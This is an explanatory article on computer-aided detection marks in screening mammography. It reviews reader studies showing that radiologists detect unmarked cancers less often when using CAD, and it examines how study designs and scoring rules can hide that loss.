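# Computer-aided detection marks in mammography and the cancers they leave unmarked

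## How mammograms are read and what a CAD mark is

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and puts a symbol called a mark on places that may be cancer. Some papers call the mark a "prompt" or "cue". A person, called the reader, looks at the mammogram and the marks and makes the decision. CAD systems leave some cancers unmarked, and since the early 2000s researchers have asked whether marks that help readers with marked cancers also make them worse at finding unmarked ones.

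### The screening decision

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms at fixed intervals, which in the United Kingdom means every three years. A radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal) and one at a slant from the side (mediolateral oblique), so a standard case has four images. The person who reads the images is often a radiologist, though British centres also train radiographers and breast clinicians to do it. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. Recall means that the reader suspects cancer, and confirming it usually takes a biopsy.

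Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms contain a cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008). The study's eight readers each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year on average. The early signs of cancer are subtle, normal breast tissue can look much like them, and readers get tired. Readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot, and others because they see the abnormality and dismiss it as harmless.

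Many programmes guard against this with double reading, in which two people read each case. The two British centres that Gilbert and colleagues studied combined the readers' opinions differently. In one, a woman came back for tests if either reader wanted her recalled, so the second reader could add recalls but not cancel them. The other centre used a five-point scale. A score of three or more from either reader meant recall, a score of two from either led to a discussion, and a score of one from both meant no recall.

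The counts below are invented but close to real ones. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) note in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that readers in everyday practice recall around 80% of cancers. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 45 of 861 cancer-free women, about 5%.

| 10,000 screened women | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
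|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64 | 496 | 560 |
| No recall | 16 | 9,424 | 9,440 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of women who have cancer, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom the reader does not recall, here 9,424 of 9,920, or 95%. Even at that specificity, only 64 of the 560 recalled women have cancer, because the cancer-free group is so much larger. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a reader who recalled nobody would be right 99.2% of the time.

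Some of the 16 missed cancers, called interval cancers, will cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the next screen is due. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, since some tumours leave no visible trace on the earlier mammogram or have not yet grown. Gilbert and colleagues cite reviews in which only 16% to 27% of interval cancers showed an abnormality on the previous films. Researchers can't fill in the bottom row of such a table on the day of the screen, because they have to wait, often for years, to learn which of the women who weren't recalled had cancer.

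### From image to mark

Most of the early British research used the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. A laser scanned each film mammogram into a digital signal, a computer searched the signal for suspicious areas, and the system displayed markers over a copy of the mammogram on a video display, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system*.

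Some details of how CAD software works are trade secrets, but the general design is public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the usual stages in its advice to manufacturers. The software first cleans up the image, for example by filtering out noise and separating the organ from its surroundings. It then measures features, which are numbers that describe a region, such as its shape. A classifier, which is a rule for combining those numbers, rates how suspicious each region is. Developers set the rule's parameters by training it on images for which they already know the answer.

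At this point the software has a list of candidate spots, each with a score. It marks only the spots that score above a threshold. A reader using a basic CAD system never sees the score of a spot that fell just below the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose the software scores five spots across several mammograms. One tumour scores 0.9 and another 0.4. A harmless knot of dense tissue scores 0.6, two crossing blood vessels 0.5, and a lymph node 0.3. With the threshold at 0.7, the software marks the first tumour, misses the second and makes no false marks. At 0.35 it marks both tumours, but also the knot and the vessels. No threshold marks only the two tumours, because the knot and the vessels score higher than the second tumour. Engineers plot this trade-off as a free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve, which shows sensitivity against the number of false marks per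 set of images. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the curve among the ways to measure performance. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so raising the curve takes a better algorithm. The ImageChecker got one in January 1999, when, according to the regulatory record *P970058 S002*, the FDA approved new software that made far fewer extraneous marks and found slightly more masses.

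CAD systems usually run two detectors, one for microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can accompany early cancer) and one for masses and distortions in the tissue. Each has its own threshold. Gilbert and colleagues used the later version of the ImageChecker and set its thresholds to find about 98% of calcifications at 1.0 false marks per four-film case, and about 85% of masses at 1.5. Readers saw a triangle for calcifications, an asterisk for a mass and a four-pointed star where the software had detected both. A larger symbol meant a higher score. According to the systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, only 15% to 20% of detected cancers appear as calcifications on a screening mammogram, so the high figure for calcifications matters less than it seems to. The review reports a sensitivity of 75% to 89% for the other signs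 of cancer, and in some cases as low as 50%.

In an early evaluation cited by Alberdi and colleagues, the ImageChecker had a sensitivity of around 90% and made an average of 2.06 marks per case. At those rates, if 1,000 women were screened and eight had cancer, it would make about 2,060 marks and detect seven of the eight cancers. Even if each of the seven were marked in both views, more than 99% of the marks would be false. Readers therefore spend most of their time with CAD dismissing its marks. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the radiologist rejected 97.4% of the marks.

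### Two kinds of unmarked cancer

A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls. CAD does not recall patients, so Alberdi and colleagues define its sensitivity as the share of cancers it marks in the right place, and its specificity as the share of cancer-free cases it leaves unmarked. The ImageChecker's specificity is low by this definition. In the sample that Gilbert and colleagues drew, 555 of 861 cancer-free cases had at least one mark, so its specificity was 36%.

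Studies also need a rule for deciding whether a mark is in the right place. Under one common rule, the software's detection is a hit if its centre lies inside the tumour's outline. Another requires the detected area and the tumour to overlap by a certain amount. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, experienced radiologists outlined each cancer and then judged whether the mark fell within the outline.

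An unmarked cancer is a cancer with no mark at its location. The software may have marked nothing on any of the four images, or it may have marked only other places, such as a harmless calcification in the opposite breast. Counting marked cases would treat the second kind as a success. Among the 312 cancer cases for which Gilbert and colleagues had marking data, 204 had a mark somewhere, but only 119 had one on the cancer. The other 85 had marks only elsewhere, and the remaining 108 cases had none.

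Those very poor proportions may partly reflect when the films were taken. All of them dated from 1996, and many of the women were diagnosed years later, so their films may have shown little or no sign of cancer. The software correctly marked the location of 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had detected at the 1996 screen.

Sensitivity measured on cancers that readers have already caught makes CAD software look better than it is, because the cancers that people overlook, and most need help finding, tend to be hard for the software too. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed a British trial with 60 cancers in its test set. The ImageChecker had correctly marked 36 of the 40 cancers that readers had found at screening (90%), but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers, all 20 of which a panel had judged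 in hindsight to be misses. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a different set of 120 cases, in which a CAD system made 340 marks, or 2.8 per case, and still left 15 of 31 interval cancers unmarked. It put marks on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases.

### When the reader sees the marks

Readers are shown the marks under one of two protocols. In second-look reading, the reader searches the mammogram unaided and comes to a view, then turns on the marks and rechecks the marked places. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start of the search. Gilbert and colleagues used a strict form of second-look reading, in which readers recorded any abnormalities they had found before opening the marks, then recorded anything further. In the trial that Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed, the organisers told readers to look at the films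 in the normal way first and gave them the marks on a paper printout.

The protocol also affects how researchers can test a device. For second-look reading, the FDA suggests that the reader give an opinion without CAD and then another with it, in the same sitting. Concurrent reading has no unaided stage to record, so each reader has to read the cases in two separate sessions, once with marks and once without. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases.

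The FDA approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998 as a second look, meant to reduce oversights. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a system that draws the radiologist's attention to marked regions after the initial reading. CancerNetwork's report of the approval said that the system raised the number of cancers found from about 80 in every 100 to almost 88. Second Look, another company's system, also had to be used after the radiologist's initial reading. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, a consultancy's copy of the regulatory file, presents it as an alternative to double reading by a second person.

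The argument for this protocol's safety is that a reader who searches as usual has already found every cancer they would recall unaided before any mark appears. The marks then send the reader back to other places, a few of which contain cancers that the first search missed, and the reader recalls some of those. Because the marks can only add to the first set of recalls, sensitivity can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. The protocol does take extra time and lead to some extra false recalls. The same reasoning applies to the either-reader rule in double reading, where the second reader is a person instead of software.

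The device's labelling stated this conclusion. According to the passage that Povyakalo and colleagues quote, a reader using the ImageChecker is no more likely to miss a cancer than in ordinary screening, provided that the reader follows the labelled instructions. The claim depends mainly on that condition, which assumes that readers who know the marks are coming will search as thoroughly as readers without software, and that they will keep every suspicion of their own that the software fails to mark. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* lists both as duties of the radiologist, who must interpret the images before seeing the marks and never disregard a finding because CAD did not mark it. Instructions cannot guarantee that readers will do either, and later reader studies cast doubt on the argument.

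Some early estimates of CAD's value took the argument for granted. Povyakalo and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Warren-Burhenne and colleagues, which estimated the potential benefit by checking which cancers the software had marked and how many radiologists had thought those cancers worth acting on without it. This method can measure only gains, because it leaves out any cancer that a reader would have recalled without CAD but does not recall when using it.

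US rules have since become more explicit about the limits of these devices. The FDA moved mammography CAD into a lower-risk class in 2020. The regulation that now applies, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires the labelling to describe the intended reading protocol and the situations in which the device may fail.

### What deep learning changed

Engineers largely decided which features older CAD systems should measure. A deep-learning detector is a many-layered neural network that learns its own features from examples. The makers of one such product, MammoScreen, trained it on large databases of biopsy-proven cancers, benign lesions and normal tissue, according to the FDA file that Innolitics reproduces.

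Newer systems also give more detailed output. MammoScreen marks individual findings and gives each a suspicion score from 1 to 10, then scores each breast and the whole examination. Saige-Dx also rates both individual findings and the whole case, as Innolitics' *Saige-Dx (3.1.0)* describes. It works on tomosynthesis, in which the machine produces a stack of thin slices through the breast. MammoScreen still applies a threshold, by default highlighting only findings that score 5 or more, so a tumour that scores 4 gets no highlight unless someone changes the setting. A low whole-case score explicitly rates the entire mammogram as unsuspicious, whereas readers had to guess what it meant when an older system left a case unmarked.

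Both products are for concurrent reading, meaning the output can appear before the reader has completed an unaided search. The first of the two assumptions behind the 1998 safety argument therefore does not hold for them.

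## Reader studies of cancers the software did not mark

If the 1998 safety argument is right, readers recall an unmarked cancer as often with CAD as without it. To test this, researchers have to measure how often readers recall the same unmarked cancers under both conditions. Comparing marked with unmarked cancers in aided readings alone would prove little, because the cancers that software misses also tend to be harder for people to see. Researchers also need enough unmarked cancers, and a CAD system that marks most cancers leaves few unmarked.

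### Marks that experimenters controlled

A commercial CAD system has one fixed level of accuracy, so in 2001 Zheng and colleagues set the accuracy of the marks themselves. Seven radiologists read mammograms in five display modes, one without marks and four that marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The modes imitated good and bad software rather than one program at different thresholds, since marking 90% of abnormalities with 0.5 false marks per image is better in both respects than marking 50% with 2. When the marking was poorer, the radiologists missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas.

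Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, studied only the unmarked areas, using the same kinds of display. Their 120 mammograms contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. One radiologist reported only what looked suspicious outside the marked regions. This reader detected 76% of the abnormalities in the mode without marks, and between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities in the modes with marks.

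The comparison with 76% may not be fair. If that figure covers all 95 abnormalities, it includes easy ones that carried marks in the other modes. At 90% marking sensitivity, only about ten abnormalities stay unmarked, and they may be the hardest to detect. This is less likely to explain the effect of false marks, because adding them should not change which abnormalities are unmarked. Yet raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 false marks per image lowered the radiologist's detection of unmarked abnormalities. Poller and colleagues concluded that with poor software, losses in unmarked areas might cancel out the gains in marked ones. However, their evidence comes from one radiologist reporting only the unmarked parts of mammograms, which nobody does in a screening programme.

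### Sixty cases with and without CAD

Alberdi and colleagues approached the question through reliability engineering, in which analysts calculate how often a system fails from how its parts fail. They modeled the reader and the CAD software as two parts of one system, which required the probability that a reader misses a cancer given that the software has missed it. The British trial that supplied their data included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so they assembled a new test set with more of them.

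The 60 cases came from R2 Technology, the maker of the ImageChecker, which had used them to train its algorithm. Software usually does better on its training cases than on new ones, so the cancers it missed there were probably hard for it to detect. The researchers wanted readers to think the new set was part of the trial, so they kept it to 60 cases, the size of each trial set. It included 30 cancers, slightly more than the 15 to 25 in the trial's sets. The software had marked only 10 of the 30 in the right place. In 11 of the other cancer cases it had marked only the wrong places, and in the remaining 9 it had made no marks.

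In Study 1, twenty readers from three screening centres read the cases with CAD. Twelve were radiologists, seven were radiographers and one was a breast clinician. All had taken part in the trial, and they had the same second-look instructions as in the trial. The study had no unaided condition because the researchers did not yet intend to compare readers with and without CAD.

Average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial, and individual readers ranged from 27% to 70%. Either the missing marks had misled the readers or the cancers were very hard to see. To find out which, the researchers ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers saw the same 60 cases without CAD. Their average sensitivity was 68%, ranging from 50% to 87%, which was significantly higher than the first group's (p < 0.001).

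The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a cancer and no recall for a cancer-free case. For Study 2, whose readers saw no marks, the rows group cases by what the software had marked.

| Type of case | Cases | Study 1, with CAD | Study 2, without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
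| Cancer-free, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Cancer-free, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Readers recalled cancers in cases with no marks less than half as often with CAD as without it, which was the widest gap. The gap was smaller, but still significant, when the software had marked only places other than the cancer. The nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers was not significant.

The paper is inconsistent about some of its counts. According to the abstract, CAD output was wrong for 50% of the cancers, but the table of cases has 20 of 30. One passage implies that eight cancers had no marks, but the table has nine. The text puts the software's specificity on this set at 27%, but 18 unmarked cases out of the 30 without cancer would make it 60%. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, a later conference abstract by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), gives 46% with CAD and 88%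 without for the cancers in cases with no marks. Both numbers appear in the earlier paper's results for Study 2, one for cancers without marks and the other for cancer-free cases without marks, so this looks like a copying mistake. The tables are the best guide because the averages calculated from their percentages and case counts, about 53% and 68%, almost exactly match the reported overall sensitivities.

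#### Cancers that may have been invisible

Sensitivity was low even in Study 2, which suggests that some of the cancers barely showed on the films. The researchers told six of the most senior or experienced Study 2 readers where each cancer was and asked them to estimate how many readers would recall it. Their estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the number of Study 2 readers who had recalled each case, although the six could look up their own decisions from that study.

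For seven cancers, at least half of the judges expected almost nobody to recall them. Two or more judges thought one of the seven was visible but difficult. The researchers treated the other six as probably undetectable by mammography and recalculated the results without them. This check was important because the researchers scored any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, so a reader who recalled a woman with an invisible tumour because of a harmless shadow would have got credit for it. Two of the seven cancers, for example, were recalled by no readers in Study 1, but by six and four readers respectively in Study 2.

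Without the six doubtful cancers, average sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without, still a significant difference. Readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancers in cases with no marks, and readers without it recalled 54%. For cancers with marks only elsewhere, the figures were 55% and 67%. Four of the six excluded cancers were in cases with no marks, which left only five cancers for the comparison of 33% with 54%. The researchers' significance tests compared two groups of readers on one fixed set of cases, so they show little about how much the gap would change with a different five cancers.

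#### Differences between the two groups of readers

The researchers designed Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1, so they could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Readers in Study 1 recalled fewer cases of every type in the table, including correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped if it had any effect. One explanation is that the readers in Study 1 were more reluctant to recall cases in general. A crude correction is to subtract the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the other gaps. This leaves a gap of 16 points for cancers in cases with no marks and four points for cancers in cases with marks elsewhere.

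The correction could be too large, because using CAD may itself have made readers more reluctant to recall patients. The make-up of the groups also gives no obvious reason to expect better results in Study 2, where only six of the 19 readers were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 in Study 1. The evidence for an effect is therefore fairly good for cases the software left entirely unmarked, but much weaker for those where it marked the wrong place.

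#### An artificial set of cases

Half of the women in the test set had cancer, far more than in real screening, so the gap between the groups may be a different size in a clinic. The high cancer rate cannot explain the gap itself, since both groups saw the same cases.

The readers' experience of the trial matters more, because it led them to expect software that missed few cancers. Each of the trial's three sets had between 7 and 13 cases with no marks, of which only one or two were cancers. The new set, used in Study 1, had 27 cases with no marks, and nine of them were cancers. The researchers deliberately did not warn the readers about this difference.

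Some readers don't seem to have noticed the change. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Eight thought the cases were no harder than those in the trial. Five found the marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

Study 1 therefore measured what happens when software suddenly gets worse, before its users can adjust. Readers who knew how often it failed might have missed fewer cancers. But cancer is so rare in routine screening that an unmarked case is nearly always cancer-free, so readers could come to trust a missing mark even more in everyday practice than they did in the trial. Alberdi and colleagues warned against applying their numbers directly to clinical practice.

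### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Taplin and colleagues avoided mismatched groups by having each radiologist read every case with and without CAD. Their study, published in December 2006, drew its cases from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998 at Group Health, a health care system in Seattle. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) describes it as the first CAD study to use a random sample of cases from a screened population, whereas earlier studies had selected visible cancers.

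Nineteen radiologists each read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, the mammograms came from 114 women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 who developed it within a year of the mammogram, and 113 who developed it in the following year.

Overall sensitivity barely changed with CAD. Without it, the radiologists recalled 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year, compared with 62.0% when they had it. The researchers then split the visible masses by whether the software had marked them.

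| Visible masses, cancer within a year | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

CAD barely raised the radiologists' sensitivity for marked masses, most of which they already recalled without it. Their sensitivity for unmarked masses fell by 7.3 percentage points, a loss of about a fifth of those they would otherwise have recalled. The effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked masses (a statistical interaction), and a similar pattern appeared for the cancers diagnosed in the second year. The interaction does not by itself prove that the fall for unmarked masses was more than chance, but that fall accounts for nearly all of the difference.

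Specificity rose from 72% to 75%. Medical Xpress describes this as 30 fewer women per thousand being called back for further tests. That figure is not a reliable estimate for everyday screening, because these radiologists recalled more than a quarter of cancer-free women, far more than readers usually do. About two-thirds of the women in the test set went on to develop cancer, which may have made the radiologists quicker to suspect it.

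This study is the better of the two pieces of evidence for harm because each radiologist was their own control, the cases came from ordinary screening, and they were not chosen to include more of the software's failures. The loss was seven points, much smaller than the 25 points in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment (21 without the doubtful cancers). Taplin thought the radiologists might have been deferring to the software, and said that the study "raises the question of whether there is a potential for CAD to do harm". He and his colleagues recommended training radiologists on what CAD tends to miss, which is masses, asymmetries and distortions of breast structure.

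### A study whose scoring ruled out losses

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003). Nineteen Italian radiologists read 120 mammograms that the Florence screening programme had passed as negative. Thirty-one of the women later developed an interval cancer. The radiologists read the whole set first without CAD and then, one to two weeks later, with it. With CAD, average sensitivity for these cancers rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of cancer-free women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

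The increase in sensitivity depends on how Ciatto and colleagues scored the readings. They counted every case a radiologist had recalled without CAD as recalled with CAD too, whatever the radiologist decided in the second session. The only change they accepted was a new recall at a place the software had marked, so sensitivity could not fall. They justified this rule by CAD's intended use, which is to add findings and never to remove them. In effect, they assumed that radiologists use CAD as instructed, which is one of the assumptions the 1998 safety argument depends on.

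The main results do not separate marked from unmarked cancers, but the discussion gives raw counts for the unmarked ones. The results section gives the number of unmarked cancers as 15 and the discussion gives it as 16, which matches the 304 readings reported there (16 cancers × 19 radiologists). The radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of the 304 readings without CAD (25%) and in 31 of the 304 with it (10%).

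These numbers allow an estimate of the rule's effect. The 248 readings that the researchers counted as successful with CAD include all 77 from the unmarked cancers. Replacing those 77 with the 31 actually recorded leaves 202 out of 589, a sensitivity of 34.3%, and reduces the benefit of CAD from about ten percentage points to two. The benefit could be smaller still, because the rule also hides cases in which a radiologist recalled a marked cancer the first time and dropped it the second.

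The fall from 77 to 31 has other possible explanations. The unaided session always came first, so some radiologists may have treated the second session as a check of the marks rather than a fresh reading. Ordinary inconsistency between sessions is a less likely explanation, since it should produce new suspicions about as often as it removes old ones.

Almost all of the unmarked cancers were very faint. The researchers had sorted the interval cancers into 11 clear misses and 20 that showed only minimal signs, and the software marked ten of the clear misses but only five of the faint ones. Without CAD, the radiologists recalled 22.3% of the faint cancers, not much more than the 16.9% of cancer-free women they recalled. Some of the recalls that disappeared with CAD were therefore probably due to chance.

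The scoring rule also exaggerates the number of false recalls. All 19 radiologists recalled more cancer-free women with CAD, but the rule did not allow recalls to decrease. Anyone who reads a set of cases twice and keeps every suspicion from both readings will recall more women, both with and without cancer. The software gave the radiologists more opportunities to recall cancer-free women by marking most of the cancer-free cases.

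### A study in which readers hardly used the marks

Cole and colleagues tested CAD on digital mammograms in a study published in October 2014. Yee (2014) reports in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* that 14 radiologists read 300 cases with iCAD's SecondLook software and another 15 read a different 300 with a newer version of the ImageChecker. Half the cases in each set were cancers. The radiologists rated each case first without CAD and then with it.

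| Average of readers | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCAD readers | 49% | 51% | 89% | 87% |
| ImageChecker readers | 51% | 53% | 87% | 86% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The radiologists kept their original rating in 97.6% of cases with the iCAD software and 98% with the ImageChecker, so a typical reader changed only six or seven of 300 ratings.

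The iCAD software detected 75% of the cancers, or about 112 of 150, while the average radiologist found about 74 without it. The software therefore marked at least 38 cancers that the average radiologist did not recall unaided, but seeing the marks led that radiologist to find only about three more. Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly with CAD, but they were not the less experienced ones.

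Yee gives no separate figure for unmarked cancers. The radiologists changed so few ratings that they can't have dropped many suspicions after seeing the marks. This is evidence against a large loss in detection when the marks appear, at least among readers who pay little attention to them. But the study could not detect a loss that had already happened during the unaided reading.

### How recording the unaided reading first can hide a loss

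Cole and colleagues used a sequential design, the procedure that the FDA suggests for second-look devices. Taplin's study used a crossover design, with separate sessions. The sequential design matches how readers are supposed to use a second-look device, but it can miss harm in two ways.

One problem with sequential studies is that readers know during the unaided reading that the marks are coming, and may search less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist who had no CAD would find 60 of 100 cancers. Expecting the marks, she finds only 55, and the marks then lead her to four more. The study would report that CAD raised her sensitivity from 55% to 59%, when it actually lowered it from 60% to 59%. The five cancers she lost do not affect the comparison, because she missed them both times. A crossover study would show the fall from 60% to 59%, because she would do the unaided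 reading in a session without CAD.

The other problem is that recording an opinion commits the reader to it. A radiologist who has just written that a shadow looks suspicious would have to contradict herself to drop it a minute later. In an ordinary clinic, she may have written nothing when the marks appear, so she can drop the suspicion without anyone knowing. A sequential study could therefore underestimate how often readers discard their own findings.

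Aided and unaided answers stay much closer together in sequential studies than in crossover studies. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, used data from two studies in which the same people gave unaided readings under both designs. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 200 patients, and 19 readers looked for polyps on CT scans of the colon from 100 patients. The correlation between aided and unaided scores was 0.89 for the chest X-rays and 0.94 for the colon scans in the sequential design, and 0.64 and 0.71 in the crossover design. The mammography studies differ in the same way. Cole's radiologists changed about 2% of their ratings, whereas readers in the British trial, who saw the cases in separate sessions, reversed about 28% of their recall decisions.

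People often change their minds about a difficult image when they see it again weeks later, so much of the 28% may be ordinary inconsistency. A closer match between the two answers therefore doesn't prove that a study is missing harm. The sequential design removes most of this inconsistency, so it can measure the average effect of CAD with fewer readings. It also shows when a reader withdraws a suspicion after seeing the marks, which a crossover study cannot separate from a change of mind between sessions.

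The results of Obuchowski and colleagues also don't support the idea that readers search less carefully when they expect marks. In the colon study, the readers' unaided sensitivity for patients with polyps was 46.6% in the crossover design and 48.7% in the sequential one, compared with 52.1% with CAD. If anything, CAD looked slightly less useful in the sequential design, and the researchers concluded that its estimated effect was similar under either design. However, these figures were averages over all lesions, whether or not the software marked them. Results from three readers of chest X-rays and 19 readers of colon scans also can't settle how people behave when they screen thousands of mammograms a year.

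If every reader in a crossover study does the unaided session first, practice or memory of the cases can look like an effect of CAD. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions to reduce such bias. Ciatto and colleagues always ran the unaided session first and left only one to two weeks between sessions, less than the four weeks the FDA now advises. Taplin and colleagues left six months, which is much safer.

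Neither design reveals a loss on unmarked cancers unless the researchers report those cancers separately. Alberdi and Taplin reported them separately in their main results, while Ciatto gave the numbers only in the discussion. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to break down their results by factors that might change a device's effect. Its examples include the type, size and location of the lesion and the imaging hardware, but not whether the device marked the lesion.

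## Why an average effect of zero can hide gains and losses

When a trial finds no average effect from CAD, readers may have ignored the marks, or the marks may have helped with some cancers and hurt with others by amounts that cancelled out. Researchers could tell these explanations apart in the British trial that preceded Alberdi and colleagues' 60-case study, because every reader had judged the same cases with and without CAD and had noted on paper which parts of the image looked suspicious.

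### A trial with no average effect

In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) studied 50 readers at five English screening centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. All had training on the ImageChecker, but none had worked with CAD before. They read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without. The researchers randomised the order of the two sessions for each reader. Readers had a paper printout in both sessions, but it showed marks only in the CAD session.

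The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 81% to 86% without CAD and 81% to 87% with it. Taylor and his team found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the raw data. Readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings (each one person's decision about one case) without CAD, and in 724 with it. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 unaided misses. If readers had recalled all 314 after seeing the marks, and had kept every recall they made unaided, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points instead of 0.6.

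A decision is aided if the reader recalls a cancer only with CAD, and hindered if the reader recalls it only without CAD. The table shows the number of each.

| Cancers | Aided decisions | Hindered decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Unmarked | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All | 220 | 202 | +18 |

Many of these 422 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between sessions, but inconsistency alone should produce about as many aided as hindered decisions, whether or not the software marked the cancer. Instead, aided decisions were more common for marked cancers and hindered decisions for unmarked ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). Neither the drop in misses for marked cancers nor the rise for unmarked ones was significant on its own. As in Taplin's study, the evidence that CAD affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence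 that it caused a loss in one of them.

The stable specificity also hid two opposite changes. With CAD, readers made 51 more false recalls in cases with marks (987, up from 936) and 61 fewer in cases without marks (102, down from 163). Only the decrease was significant. The absence of marks therefore helped readers avoid recalling women who did not have cancer.

### What the readers had pointed to

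Like the 60-case study, the trial gave readers credit for recalling a woman with cancer even if a harmless spot had prompted the recall. To find out how often this happened, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues examined 2,889 paper reports on 59 of the 60 cancers in *CAD in mammography* (2008). For each case, they traced the software's marks and the cancer's location, as recorded by an expert radiologist, onto a transparent sheet, then laid it over each reader's diagram to see whether the reader had noted the same places.

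All 50 readers recalled 14 of the cancers in both sessions, so the researchers focused on the other 45. In about 13.5% of recalls, the reader did not correctly identify the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without it, but only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer in both sessions. The 13.5% depends on how strictly one defines a correct identification, and the researchers planned to try other definitions.

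The expert had identified 82 features of cancer in the 45 cases. The software had marked 48 correctly, left 33 unmarked and marked one as the wrong type of abnormality. The researchers grouped the wrongly marked feature with the unmarked ones. Readers rated each feature they noted from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as suspicious.

| Features of cancer | Number | Change with CAD in the chance of noting the feature | Change with CAD in the chance of judging it suspicious |
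|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 48 | +0.0163 | +0.0202 |
| Unmarked or wrongly marked | 34 | −0.0470 | −0.0372 |
| All | 82 | −0.0099 | −0.0036 |

With CAD, readers were about two percentage points more likely to judge a marked feature suspicious and almost four points less likely to judge an unmarked one suspicious. The overall changes in the bottom row were not significant, but those in the two rows above it were. The researchers used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests. Even so, the increase for marked features was barely significant, with a lower confidence bound of 0.0001, compared with 0.012 for the decrease for unmarked features.

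Both correct and false marks clearly influenced readers. A mark made them 4.9 percentage points more likely to judge a harmless spot suspicious and 2.8 points more likely to judge a cancer suspicious. The harmless spots were all on the mammograms of women who had cancer, so these figures do not show how many healthy women the marks would cause readers to recall.

This is good evidence that readers are more likely to miss an unmarked cancer when they use CAD. Each reader was tested with and without CAD, in random order, and the researchers checked that readers had picked out the cancer itself. However, the study relied on one expert's judgement of where the cancers were, tested only one CAD system, and used readers who were new to CAD.

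### How many cancers the software has to mark

Whether CAD helps overall depends on the gain on marked cancers, the loss on unmarked ones and the share of cancers the software marks. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) express a reader's overall chance of missing a cancer as the average of the chance when the software has marked the cancer and the chance when it has not, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

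The effect of CAD can be averaged in the same way. Let *p* be the share of features that the software marks, *g* the gain for a marked feature and *l* the loss for an unmarked one. A share *p* of the features gains *g*, and the remaining share, 1 − *p*, loses *l*, so:

net effect = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

With the figures for suspicious features, this gives:

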